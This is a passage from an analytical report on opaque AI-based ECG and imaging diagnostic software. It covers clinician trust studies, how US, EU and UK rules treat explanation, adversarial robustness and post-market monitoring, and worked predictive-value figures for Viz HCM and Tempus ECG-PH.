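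Participants also knew that their answers would not affect any patient. In most experiments they worked through a few cases on a computer, without examining anyone or learning what happened to the patients. Researchers often include far more software errors than a usable product would make, because otherwise they would need a very large number of cases to study wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Clinicians who saw errors that often at work might soon start ignoring the software's advice or get better at spotting its mistakes.

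Results from more realistic settings are mixed. The emergency physicians ignored an accurate model in real work, but in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which used a physical simulation, doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing an AI's recommendation. Nicolson's and Chanda's participants always saw explanations last, so practice or fatigue could also have influenced the results. Jabbour's study avoided this by randomly assigning clinicians to see explanations or not.

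### Whether more trust is a good thing

Many studies treat higher trust as a success, and clinicians connect trust with understanding. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents said that knowing how AI generates its outputs increases trust. But Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation may be persuasive yet offer little evidence that a prediction is dependable. A manufacturer could therefore use such an explanation to raise trust without showing that the model is reliable.

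*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that under-reliance on a model can harm clinical performance just as over-reliance can. Nicolson's participants, for example, would have made smaller errors if they had relied on the model more. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review arguing that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. Clinicians with appropriate trust would trust the model more where it is usually right and less where it is often wrong.

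*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found only 11 of 57 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or a related bias. Ordinary explanations may be poorly suited to producing this match. In one study of chemotherapy prescribing that Rosenbacke's team reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones. Interviews by the same researchers suggested that this was because some clinicians skipped the explanations and others looked in them for confirmation of what they already thought.

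Both studies with positive safety results in the 2026 review used designs meant to interrupt this habit. One added friction to the software's use, and the other gave contrasting explanations instead of supporting only one answer. Such designs take time, which may limit their use in a busy clinic.

A simpler option is to show how certain the model is. But when the software in the melanoma study displayed its certainty along with the explanation, clinicians trusted confident and uncertain predictions about equally, with average scores of 6.95 and 6.96. They may put more weight on evidence about the model as a whole than on its certainty about each prediction. One of Nicolson's participants wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed to use it confidently. The clinicians interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues similarly valued explainability but did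 not consider it essential.

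## What regulators require of opaque diagnostic software

In official documents on medical AI, transparency mostly means telling users what a device is for, what data its developers used and how well it performed. A manufacturer can do all of that even if nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers. US regulators do not require AI-ECG software to explain its individual answers. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring this, but the relevant duties do not begin for medical devices until August 2028.

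### The special controls for AI-ECG

When the FDA authorised Viz HCM in 2023, it created the US device type most relevant here, "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (21 CFR 870.2380). It attached special controls to the type, which, unlike guidance, bind every later product of that type. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's running list of announcements, includes the Federal Register order on this classification among its September 2026 announcements.

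This device type also covers software for conditions other than the one Viz HCM flags. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists software that flags possible coronary artery disease, and the FDA also places software that flags possible leaking heart valves under this regulation.

The FDA's definition of this device type covers software that uses signals such as an ECG to suggest that a patient may have a particular condition and needs further tests. It excludes software meant to detect arrhythmias. Most of this software is therefore for conditions that a clinician cannot reliably see on the tracing, which is where opacity causes the most trouble. If the FDA considered explanation essential anywhere in cardiology, it would probably require it here.

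As the FDA set them in 2023, the controls require the following:

- **Clinical testing.** The manufacturer must test the software on real-world data that it did not use in development, from at least three geographically diverse sites that contributed nothing to training. It must report results for each site, relevant demographic group and type of recording equipment, and justify its accuracy targets by the risks of follow-up testing.
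- **Software documentation.** This includes a description of the model, its inputs and outputs, and the patients it supports. The manufacturer must also explain how recording hardware affects performance and how the software handles poor signals.
- **Human-factors assessment.** The manufacturer must assess whether the intended users, in their usual setting, might misinterpret the output.
- **Labelling.** Users must receive the test results, including those for subgroups, along with the expected minimum performance and the groups for whom the software may work badly. The label must warn them not to treat the absence of a flag as ruling out follow-up.

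Nothing on the list requires the software to show why it flagged a particular patient. The manufacturer describes the model in its documentation, but clinicians need not be able to understand the description. The closest users get to an explanation is guidance on interpreting the output and on typical follow-up tests, and this guidance can be the same for every patient.

The FDA identified four risks to health from this type of device: wrong results, a model that is biased or fails to generalise, use with patients or equipment the device does not support, and over-reliance on the output when deciding on follow-up. It did not list opacity or deliberate attack as separate risks. It addresses bias and poor generalisation through clinical testing and labelling, much as London, and Durán and Jongsma, would recommend. It addresses over-reliance through human-factors assessment and labelling.

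This approach depends on the quality of the tests, and the FDA seems to have interpreted its own controls generously. All three hospitals in the Viz HCM study were in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in Salem. The study included only 31 Black patients with the disease, so its estimate of sensitivity for them had a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 79%. The study could also count patients as healthy without a scan if their medical records never mentioned the disease, so it could have recorded a false alarm when the software correctly flagged someone whom doctors had never diagnosed.

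In the human-factors test, 16 clinicians worked through two scenarios. None made a use error, and all understood that they should not base a diagnosis on the flag. But the test was small. Even if 17% of users were prone to some error, a group of 16 would avoid it about one time in twenty. The test also measured whether people understood the product when they first used it. Over-reliance is more likely to develop over months, as clinicians get used to the software being right or stop reading its warnings.

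The FDA called missed cases the primary risk. It wrote in its summary that specificity is high enough to address this risk, which looks like a mistake, since specificity measures how well a test avoids false alarms. In practice, the protection against missed cases is the warning on the label.

The agency has nevertheless defended testing before sale. In October 2025 it received a petition to exempt some radiology AI, including software that detects or helps diagnose disease on scans, from part of the 510(k) process. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused in April 2026 because of variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale. A Federal Register notice on exempting these devices followed in September. The decision affects a large market, since AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes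 down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared through this route in 2025. The reported reasons all concern performance and how to check it, rather than whether the software's results can be explained.

### Where explanation has legal force in the United States

Explanation matters for the decision-support software that Congress excluded from the device rules. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (version of 29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

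Software that analyses an ECG signal fails another of the criteria, even if its logic is easy to follow. One of the FDA's examples is a program that examines five consecutive gaps between heartbeats, taken from a portable heart monitor. A doctor could check a rule about five numbers by hand, but the FDA still treats the program as a device, whether it diagnoses atrial fibrillation or only notes a possible irregularity and recommends more tests.

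The rules may not apply once a person has interpreted the ECG. A clinician's written comment that the tracing shows signs of atrial fibrillation counts as medical information, so software that uses the diagnosis to list treatment options could be exempt. Software that supports urgent decisions can still be regulated. For example, a program might combine the ST-segment changes written in an ECG report with blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The program doesn't analyze the ECG signal itself, but the FDA regards it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

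For software that does not analyse signals or images, the FDA recommends that developers explain "the basis" by stating in plain language what information the software uses, its general method (which may be machine learning), what data they relied on and the validation results. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. These recommendations do not require a model whose every step a person can follow.

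One example in the guidance goes further. It describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and gives doctors a summary of its performance. The FDA still concludes that doctors cannot review the basis for its suggestions, for three reasons:

- The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record.
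- Doctors cannot tell whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed across sites and types of patient.
- Doctors have no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

The last objection nearly amounts to a demand for an explanation of each result. A developer could easily meet it with an interpretable model. The developer of an opaque model might offer a list of Shapley values, but the guidance does not settle whether that would be enough. Accepting such a list would be risky, because a post-hoc explanation that misrepresents the model could then help the model avoid review.

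Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions Congress had not written into the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The 2026 version is more permissive in places. The FDA will now not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This includes, for example, software that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the software if it instead predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

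The revision did not similarly loosen the rule on reviewing the basis for the software's output. At a town hall in March 2026, FDA staff said the agency's advice on this point had not fundamentally changed. They added that developers should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

Under US law, then, providing an explanation is one way to keep a product out of device regulation, but a regulated product does not need one. This makes sense if doctors who can see the basis for advice will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will, since clinicians still followed a biased model when heat maps showed it was relying on the wrong features. The parallel is loose because those maps explained X-ray readings, which fall outside the exemption, and because a doctor can check advice against a written guideline more easily than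 against a heat map. The FDA partly recognises the problem. It cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and says that doctors facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review anything.

### The unfinished guidance on AI devices

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on applications to sell AI-enabled devices and on managing the devices afterwards, but it has been slow to finish the document. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on a second-tier list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the final version had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. By 25 November, the FDA had not listed it among its announcements.

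The draft treats transparency as giving users important information in a form they can understand. It recommends telling them that the device uses AI and describing the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop it, its performance in different groups, and its known limitations. A manufacturer could present this in a model card, a short standardised summary. The makers of an opaque ECG network could complete such a card without being able to explain why the network flagged a particular patient.

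The FDA's draft is more specific about security than any binding US rule. It names threats particular to AI, including data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and model evasion, another name for an attack with adversarial examples. It recommends that manufacturers address such threats in the security part of their applications. The draft is not yet the FDA's settled position, and even a final version would only be a recommendation.

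The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026 and plans draft guidance on the subject. A US senator has also released draft legislation that would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from a professional society for regulatory staff.

### Cybersecurity duties under section 524B

Binding US duties on security come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. AI-ECG software that receives recordings over a hospital network and sends alerts to a phone would normally qualify. Anyone applying to sell such a device must:

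- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address security vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates, with urgent ones for critical flaws
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product

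These duties apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. The FDA received the application for Viz HCM on 10 January, so it reviewed the product's security under guidance from 2014.

Section 524B deals mainly with the weaknesses of ordinary software. If researchers find a flaw in an open-source component that lets an outsider into a hospital's ECG system, the manufacturer and the hospital can check the bill of materials to see whether their product contains that component. An update can then fix the flaw. An adversarial weakness, however, lies in what the network has learned, so a list of components would not reveal it, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model.

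The statute does not mention adversarial examples, and no US rule sets a minimum accuracy under attack or requires a manufacturer of ECG software to measure it. One could argue that a network that can be fooled by tiny changes to its input does not meet the standard of reasonable assurance, and the 2025 draft gives that argument some support.

Ordinary security offers some protection, because an intruder who cannot reach the recordings or the recorder cannot exploit the network's weakness. It does not stop a dishonest insider with legitimate access, such as the clinic in Finlayson and colleagues' example.

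### Changing a model after clearance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is a problem for neural networks, which developers may want to retrain whenever they obtain better data. Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

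In such a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For an ECG network, the plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new brand of machine, as long as sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test recordings stay above stated limits. Changing the network to detect a second disease would probably require a new application to the regulator.

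The FDA has built predetermined change control plans into at least one device type. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an order effective 17 June 2026, covers software that comes with such a plan. The FDA also published hypothetical examples of plans for novel devices in October 2026.

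A change control plan partly addresses Véliz and colleagues' objection that algorithms, unlike drugs, change after testing, because the manufacturer plans the changes and has to test them. A plan also makes it easier to fix a model that has gone out of date, but someone must first notice that it has got worse. The special controls for AI-ECG do not require routine checks of accuracy after sale. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but they may never learn of a missed heart condition.

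### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to diagnostic AI. One, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied to new devices since May 2021 and covers all medical device software. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic decisions into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must then assess the product or its manufacturer's procedures before sale.

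The regulation requires manufacturers to show that software performs reliably, to evaluate it clinically and to develop it according to the state of the art, including for information security. They must also run a surveillance system after sale and, for devices in class IIa and above, produce periodic safety reports. The regulation does not mention artificial intelligence or require software to explain its results.

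The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic ECG software is in this group. Three of the Act's articles directly address opacity and vulnerability to attack.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or professional using the system, such as a hospital. This could mean that the system must give reasons for its output. A weaker reading is that a cardiologist need only know what a score of 0.97 means, how often such scores are wrong and what to do next. The article's details favour the weaker reading. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that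 some lawful systems will have no such ability. No court has tested either reading, because the duties have not begun.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. These duties are hard to apply to findings that clinicians cannot see, such as a weakly pumping heart, because a cardiologist can override the system's flag but has little basis for doing so without an ultrasound scan.

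Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". US law has no binding equivalent. Article 15 does not specify how strong an attack a model must withstand or how much accuracy it may lose, so much depends on technical standards. A manufacturer whose defence sharply lowered accuracy on unaltered ECGs, as adversarial training did in one of Wiedeman and Wang's tests, could reasonably argue that the defence was inappropriate and that securing the recordings would protect patients better.

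These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Products already on sale when the duties begin will generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

Medical devices may become exempt from most of these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a different part of the Act's list of regulated products, which would mean that Articles 13 to 15 no longer applied to them directly. Instead, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements into account when it made more detailed rules under the Medical Device Regulation. Supporters of such a change argue that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. But the only explicit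 duty on adversarial examples in any of these regimes would then depend on rules that the Commission has not yet written.

The belief that Europe requires explainable diagnosis may also come from two rights to an explanation, neither of which normally covers diagnosis. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions about them, but only when the decision involves a system on a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not diagnosis in general. The EU's data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. This right is aimed at decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it normally doesn't cover a diagnosis that a doctor reviews.

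The boundary between automated and human decisions is not always clear. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A hospital that acted on every flag without further thought might therefore have to explain more than one whose doctors exercised their own judgement.

### The United Kingdom and the joint principles

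Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law and contain no provisions on explaining AI. It also accepts many products that carry the EU's CE mark. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), included interpretability in its 2022 reform programme as Project Glass Box. The project was meant to produce guidance on how far people's ability to interpret a model affects its safety and effectiveness, which leaves open whether a device must be interpretable.

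In June 2024 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. They thus accept that the logic will sometimes be unavailable. They also distinguish transparency from explainability, which is how far someone can explain the logic so that a person can understand it.

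Regulators are still working together, but their attention has moved to systems that are harder to test than an ECG classifier. At a conference in Boston, US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### The regimes compared

The table covers software that flags a possible heart condition from an ECG.

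| Regime | Explanation of an output | Validation | Robustness to attack | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: special controls and general device law | Not required | Independent data from at least three sites, with subgroup results | Security plan, updates and component list; adversarial examples not named | Security flaws and reports of harm or malfunction; no routine accuracy checks in the special controls |
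| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Not mentioned | Clinical evaluation and software validation | General information security | Surveillance system and periodic safety reports |
| EU: AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output; reasons for each answer not clearly required | Tested and declared accuracy; rules on data quality | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | Monitoring plan and automatic logs |
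| Great Britain: 2002 regulations | Not mentioned | Clinical evaluation and software validation | No AI-specific rule | Surveillance duties, strengthened in 2025 |

In all of these markets, a manufacturer can currently sell an ECG network that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't have to publish how the network performs under adversarial attack. A hospital that wants explanations or attack tests has to ask for them when it buys the software.

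## What cleared devices tell their users

Before asking a manufacturer for explanations or attack tests, a hospital can read the FDA's public summaries of the devices it authorises, which describe what each device does and how its maker tested it. These summaries are good evidence of what the software shows clinicians, because the FDA reviews that output. They are weaker evidence about everything else, because the manufacturer's user instructions and confidential application to the FDA may describe tests that the summary leaves out.

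### Flags, scores and boxes

The evidence is clearest for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 such products, clearing some again as new versions appeared. Of these products, 59% were triage tools, which flag suspicious scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner but do not mark the image. Another 19% were detection tools, which mark possible lesions. Most of the rest helped with diagnosis, for example by scoring a lesion from 1 to 10.

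The most common output was a yes or no. More products gave no explanation than gave any one type, even if a box drawn around a lesion counts as an explanation because it shows where the software found something. Among products that gave an explanation, such location marks were by far the most common type. Five products described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one retrieved similar reference images. No product offered a counterfactual.

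This matters less for triage tools than it seems. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage tools, and a radiologist who opens a flagged scan can look for the blood. The greater danger is that someone treats an unflagged scan as clear. The FDA has written to remind health care providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

### What a typical summary contains

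In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025, covering devices of all kinds, and analysed 519. Only 18 summaries (3.5% of those analysed, or 1.6% of those screened) disclosed a method of explanation, usually a generic visualisation, a saliency map or a highlighted region. The yearly share never exceeded 5.5%, and in 2023 it was zero.

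These percentages are probably too low. The team searched for words such as "explainability" and "interpretable", then read the passages it found. It also checked some summaries without those words, but it could easily have missed one that only described boxes around lesions. Many AI devices also make no diagnosis that would need explaining.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found sensitivity in 24.0%, specificity in 22.0% and positive predictive value in 6.2%. Some of these gaps may be reasonable, because some of the devices were scanners, for which sensitivity to a disease is not the obvious measure. Only 4.5% of the summaries gave the demographic characteristics of the people studied, an omission that is harder to excuse.

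Manufacturers are not much more open about the model itself. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, reviewed 1,016 devices in 2026. It found specific information about the algorithm for 55.8% of them, but counted the words "machine learning" as specific enough. For another 15.6%, it found no detail about AI. Fewer than a fifth of the devices had cited prospective validation, in which researchers decide on the test before collecting the data.

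### Two ECG products

The published summaries for Viz HCM and Tempus ECG-PH contain more information than most. Both report sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and the characteristics of the test patients, so they show what a clinician can learn when a manufacturer is fairly open.

When Viz HCM flags an ECG for possible hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the clinician can receive a notification on a phone and open the tracing.

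The FDA (2026) cleared Tempus ECG-PH on 21 August. The software looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries that carry blood to the lungs. It is meant for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the condition. It receives 5,000 voltages from each of eight ECG leads, along with the patient's age and sex. Its model turns the 40,000 voltages into a risk score and compares the score with a threshold. The clinician sees only "Elevated PH Risk Detected" or "Elevated PH Risk Not Detected", unless the software cannot classify the recording.

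The product has no screen of its own. It sends the result to other hospital software, such as the patient record system, and that software determines how the message looks. Users don't see the score, so the message is the same for a patient just above the threshold and one far above it. The manufacturer describes the score as uncalibrated, which means a score of 0.6 does not necessarily indicate a 60% chance of disease.

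### One hundred flags

In its clearance study, Tempus ECG-PH detected 551 of 627 patients with pulmonary hypertension, a sensitivity of 87.9%. It correctly left 186 of 260 patients without the condition unflagged, a specificity of 71.5%. The manufacturer assumes that 5.6% of the intended patients have the condition. Out of 10,000 such patients, 560 would have it, which gives:

PPV = (560 × 0.879) / [(560 × 0.879) + (9,440 × 0.285)] = 15.5%

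Viz HCM, with a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%, had a PPV of 13.7% at its assumed prevalence of 0.2%.

A clinician who followed up 100 flags from each product would find roughly the following:

| | Viz HCM | Tempus ECG-PH |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested to produce 100 flags | 10,000 | 315 |
| Flagged patients with the disease | 14 | 15 |
| Flagged patients without it | 86 | 85 |
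| Patients with the disease who were not flagged | 6 | 2 |

The two PPVs are almost the same, but Viz HCM flags about one patient in 100 and Tempus ECG-PH almost one in three. A Viz HCM flag is strong evidence of disease, multiplying the odds that the patient has it by about 79, while a Tempus ECG-PH flag is weak evidence, multiplying them by about 3. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The PPVs are still similar because the disease Viz HCM detects is rare and the one Tempus ECG-PH detects is fairly common.

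A flag can be useful even when most flagged patients don't have the disease. Scanning 100 randomly chosen patients from the intended population would find five or six with pulmonary hypertension, compared with about 15 among 100 flagged patients. About one in 100 unflagged patients would have it, but the manufacturer warns that the absence of a flag does not rule it out. It also warns against invasive tests based on the flag alone. The FDA accepted Viz HCM's many false flags because hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is hard to diagnose and routine follow-up carries little risk.

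### How firm the Tempus figures are

The 87.9% sensitivity applies to a stricter definition of disease than the one in the product's stated purpose. Tempus ECG-PH is meant to detect an average pressure above 20 mmHg in the lung arteries, which doctors measure by passing a catheter into the right side of the heart or estimate by ultrasound. For patients measured by catheter, the headline figure uses a threshold of 25 mmHg instead. With the lower threshold, sensitivity is 82.7% and PPV is 14.7%. The counts imply that the software found only 74 of the 129 patients between the two thresholds, or 57%. It therefore does worst with milder disease, where an early warning might be most valuable.

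The choice of healthy patients may also make the product look more accurate than it is. Patients who had only an ultrasound counted as free of the disease if the scan showed no sign of it and the left side of the heart worked normally. Those whose valve measurement fell between the limits for "healthy" and "ill" were in neither group. A breathless patient in a clinic may well have another heart problem, and the software might flag that patient more often. Among patients checked by catheter, specificity was 65.2% and PPV 12.7%, but few of them were healthy, so the estimate is rough.

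The manufacturer's summary describes the 15.5% PPV as "observed in the study", but it was calculated from the assumed prevalence. In the study itself, about three quarters of the patients had the disease, and 89% of the flags were correct.

The prevalence of pulmonary hypertension also varies between groups of patients. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, puts it at roughly 1% in the population and up to 10% in adults over 65. If a hospital ignored the product's instructions and ran it on everybody with the same accuracy, PPV would fall to 3%. At 10% prevalence, with the accuracy reported for patients aged 65 or over, PPV would be about 24%.

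### Checking the calculation against hospital records

Several hospitals have reported how often Viz.ai's algorithm was right. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* describes using the algorithm on the first ECGs of 45,873 adults. At the lowest of the three thresholds examined, it flagged 1,265 people. Of these, 511 already had a diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, 63 were newly diagnosed with it, and 691 had no clinical evidence of it.

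By the usual definition, PPV was 574/1,265, or 45%. But a doctor learns nothing from a flag on a patient already known to have the disease. Excluding those patients, PPV was 63/754, or 8.4%, somewhat lower than the 13.7% in the FDA summary. About one flag in twelve therefore led to a new diagnosis. The Mayo clinician who began disregarding flags had complained about warnings for patients with known heart disease, which made up 40% of the flags here. Removing them would spare doctors some pointless alerts, but a larger proportion of the remaining flags would be false.

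The published figures for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy vary widely with the group tested. *Advanced Diagnosis* in the table is short for *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG and Differences Based on Ethnicity*, a study in which more than half of the patients had the disease.

| Patients | Share with the disease | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| *Advanced Diagnosis* | Over 50% | 94% |
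| Viz HCM clearance study | 9% | 89% |
| Cleveland Clinic, everyone | At least 1.3% | 45% |
| FDA summary's assumed population | 0.2% | 14% |
| Cleveland Clinic, without known cases | At least 0.1% | 8% |

A company could quote the first figure and a critic the last, and both would be correct.

Viz HCM also flags more people in practice than the roughly 1% of patients implied by its clearance figures. According to EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, five US health systems ran the algorithm on nearly 146,000 ECGs, and about 3% triggered an alert. Researchers changed the alert threshold during the study, which nearly halved the proportion flagged.

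### Performance figures or a saliency map

Knowing that about one flag in seven is correct helps a cardiologist decide whether to order an ultrasound scan for a flagged patient. A saliency map would add little. More than 90% of patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy have abnormal ECGs, but according to Cleveland Clinic the abnormalities overlap with those of many other conditions. The clinic's falsely flagged patients had diagnoses such as high blood pressure and aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, both of which can also thicken the heart muscle. A map that highlighted the T wave might look equally convincing for a true flag and a false one. Knowing that patients with these conditions often trigger false flags would help the cardiologist more.

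*Evaluating Explainability* points out that medical imaging has no agreed way to test the quality of explanations, and that untrustworthy information can make users perform worse. It proposes checking whether a heat map is consistent, plausible and faithful to the model before testing whether it helps people. A map that had not passed such tests would add little to either Viz HCM or Tempus ECG-PH.

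The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered a heat map and a confidence level the most essential outputs of software for chest X-rays. One said the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Greater confidence does not guarantee a better diagnosis. But a radiologist can at least inspect the highlighted part of the lung, whereas a cardiologist cannot confirm high pressure in the lung arteries from the highlighted part of an ECG.

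The radiologists also asked for a confidence level, which would suit both ECG products. Sensitivity and specificity are the same for every patient, so they cannot help users tell which of the 100 flags are true, but the hidden score can. Cleveland Clinic's figures imply that roughly 60% of patients who scored at least 0.95 had the disease, compared with fewer than a third of those who scored between 0.85 and 0.90. These estimates include patients with a known diagnosis, but they show how much information users lose when they see only a flag.

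Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients* describes an attempt to turn Viz HCM's scores into probabilities of disease. Researchers ran the algorithm on nearly 71,000 patients, and cardiologists reviewed the records of the 1,522 it flagged. The team then used logistic regression to match the probabilities to the diagnoses in those records, which did not require interpreting the network. With these probabilities, a doctor could tell a patient "about a 60 percent chance" instead of "high risk", and see the patients with the highest probabilities first.

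Viz.ai sponsored the study, and the researchers do not know whether the same approach would work at other hospitals. They also warn against using the probabilities to exclude lower-risk flagged patients from review.

### What the summaries leave out

The Viz HCM summary lists four countries (the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil) instead of the race of the patients in the training data, so readers cannot tell how many were Black or Asian. Tempus reports that 96% of its 532,528 training ECGs came from White patients and 2% from Black patients. In the clearance study, sensitivity was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients (90.1% against 87.4%) and specificity was slightly lower (66.7% against 69.8%). Only 42 Black patients without the disease took part, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in false alarms.

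The FDA summary for Viz HCM does not explain two differences in the device's performance. The device missed 39% of the women with the disease and 25% of the men, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its sensitivity was also 73.9% at one hospital and 57.5% at another. The summary mentions separate analyses for patients with other illnesses and other ECG abnormalities but omits the results. With those results, doctors might have known about false positives in patients with high blood pressure before Cleveland Clinic found them.

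The Tempus summary does not report how often the software fails to classify a recording. Its performance figures may also go out of date, because the authorised change plan allows the company to retrain the model and add new ECG machines. The company has a procedure for telling users about such changes through the label, so a hospital would need to check the current label as well as the August 2026 summary.

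Neither summary reports a test against adversarial examples. Tempus states only that it completed its cybersecurity activities and appropriately mitigated the risks. The company may have tested deliberate attacks without publishing the results, but a buyer cannot tell. Salih and colleagues found evidence of robustness in 57.6% of the summaries they analysed, but it mostly concerned whether a device gave the same result when someone repeated the measurement, not whether it withstood deliberate changes to the input.

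## Use, trials and harm after clearance

If opacity or fear of attack were keeping medical AI out of clinics, it should affect how people use products already cleared for sale. Insurance bills give a partial count of use, and randomised trials show how often clinicians act on a model's alerts. Records of recalls and injuries might show whether opacity or attacks have caused harm.

### What insurers have paid for

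US clinics and hospitals bill insurers using procedure codes, some of which apply only to medical AI. By 2023 the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, but only 16 uses of AI had their own codes. Only two of these uses had more than 10,000 claims each in a database of 16 billion claims, roughly 40% of those filed in the US between January 2015 and June 2023. They were estimating blood flow through the coronary arteries from a CT scan (67,306 claims) and diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina (15,097). Twelve of the 16 uses had 1,000 claims or fewer, including two with none.

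The low totals could reflect reluctance or how recently the codes were introduced. Fifteen of the 16 codes dated from 2021 or later, and the median age was 374 days.

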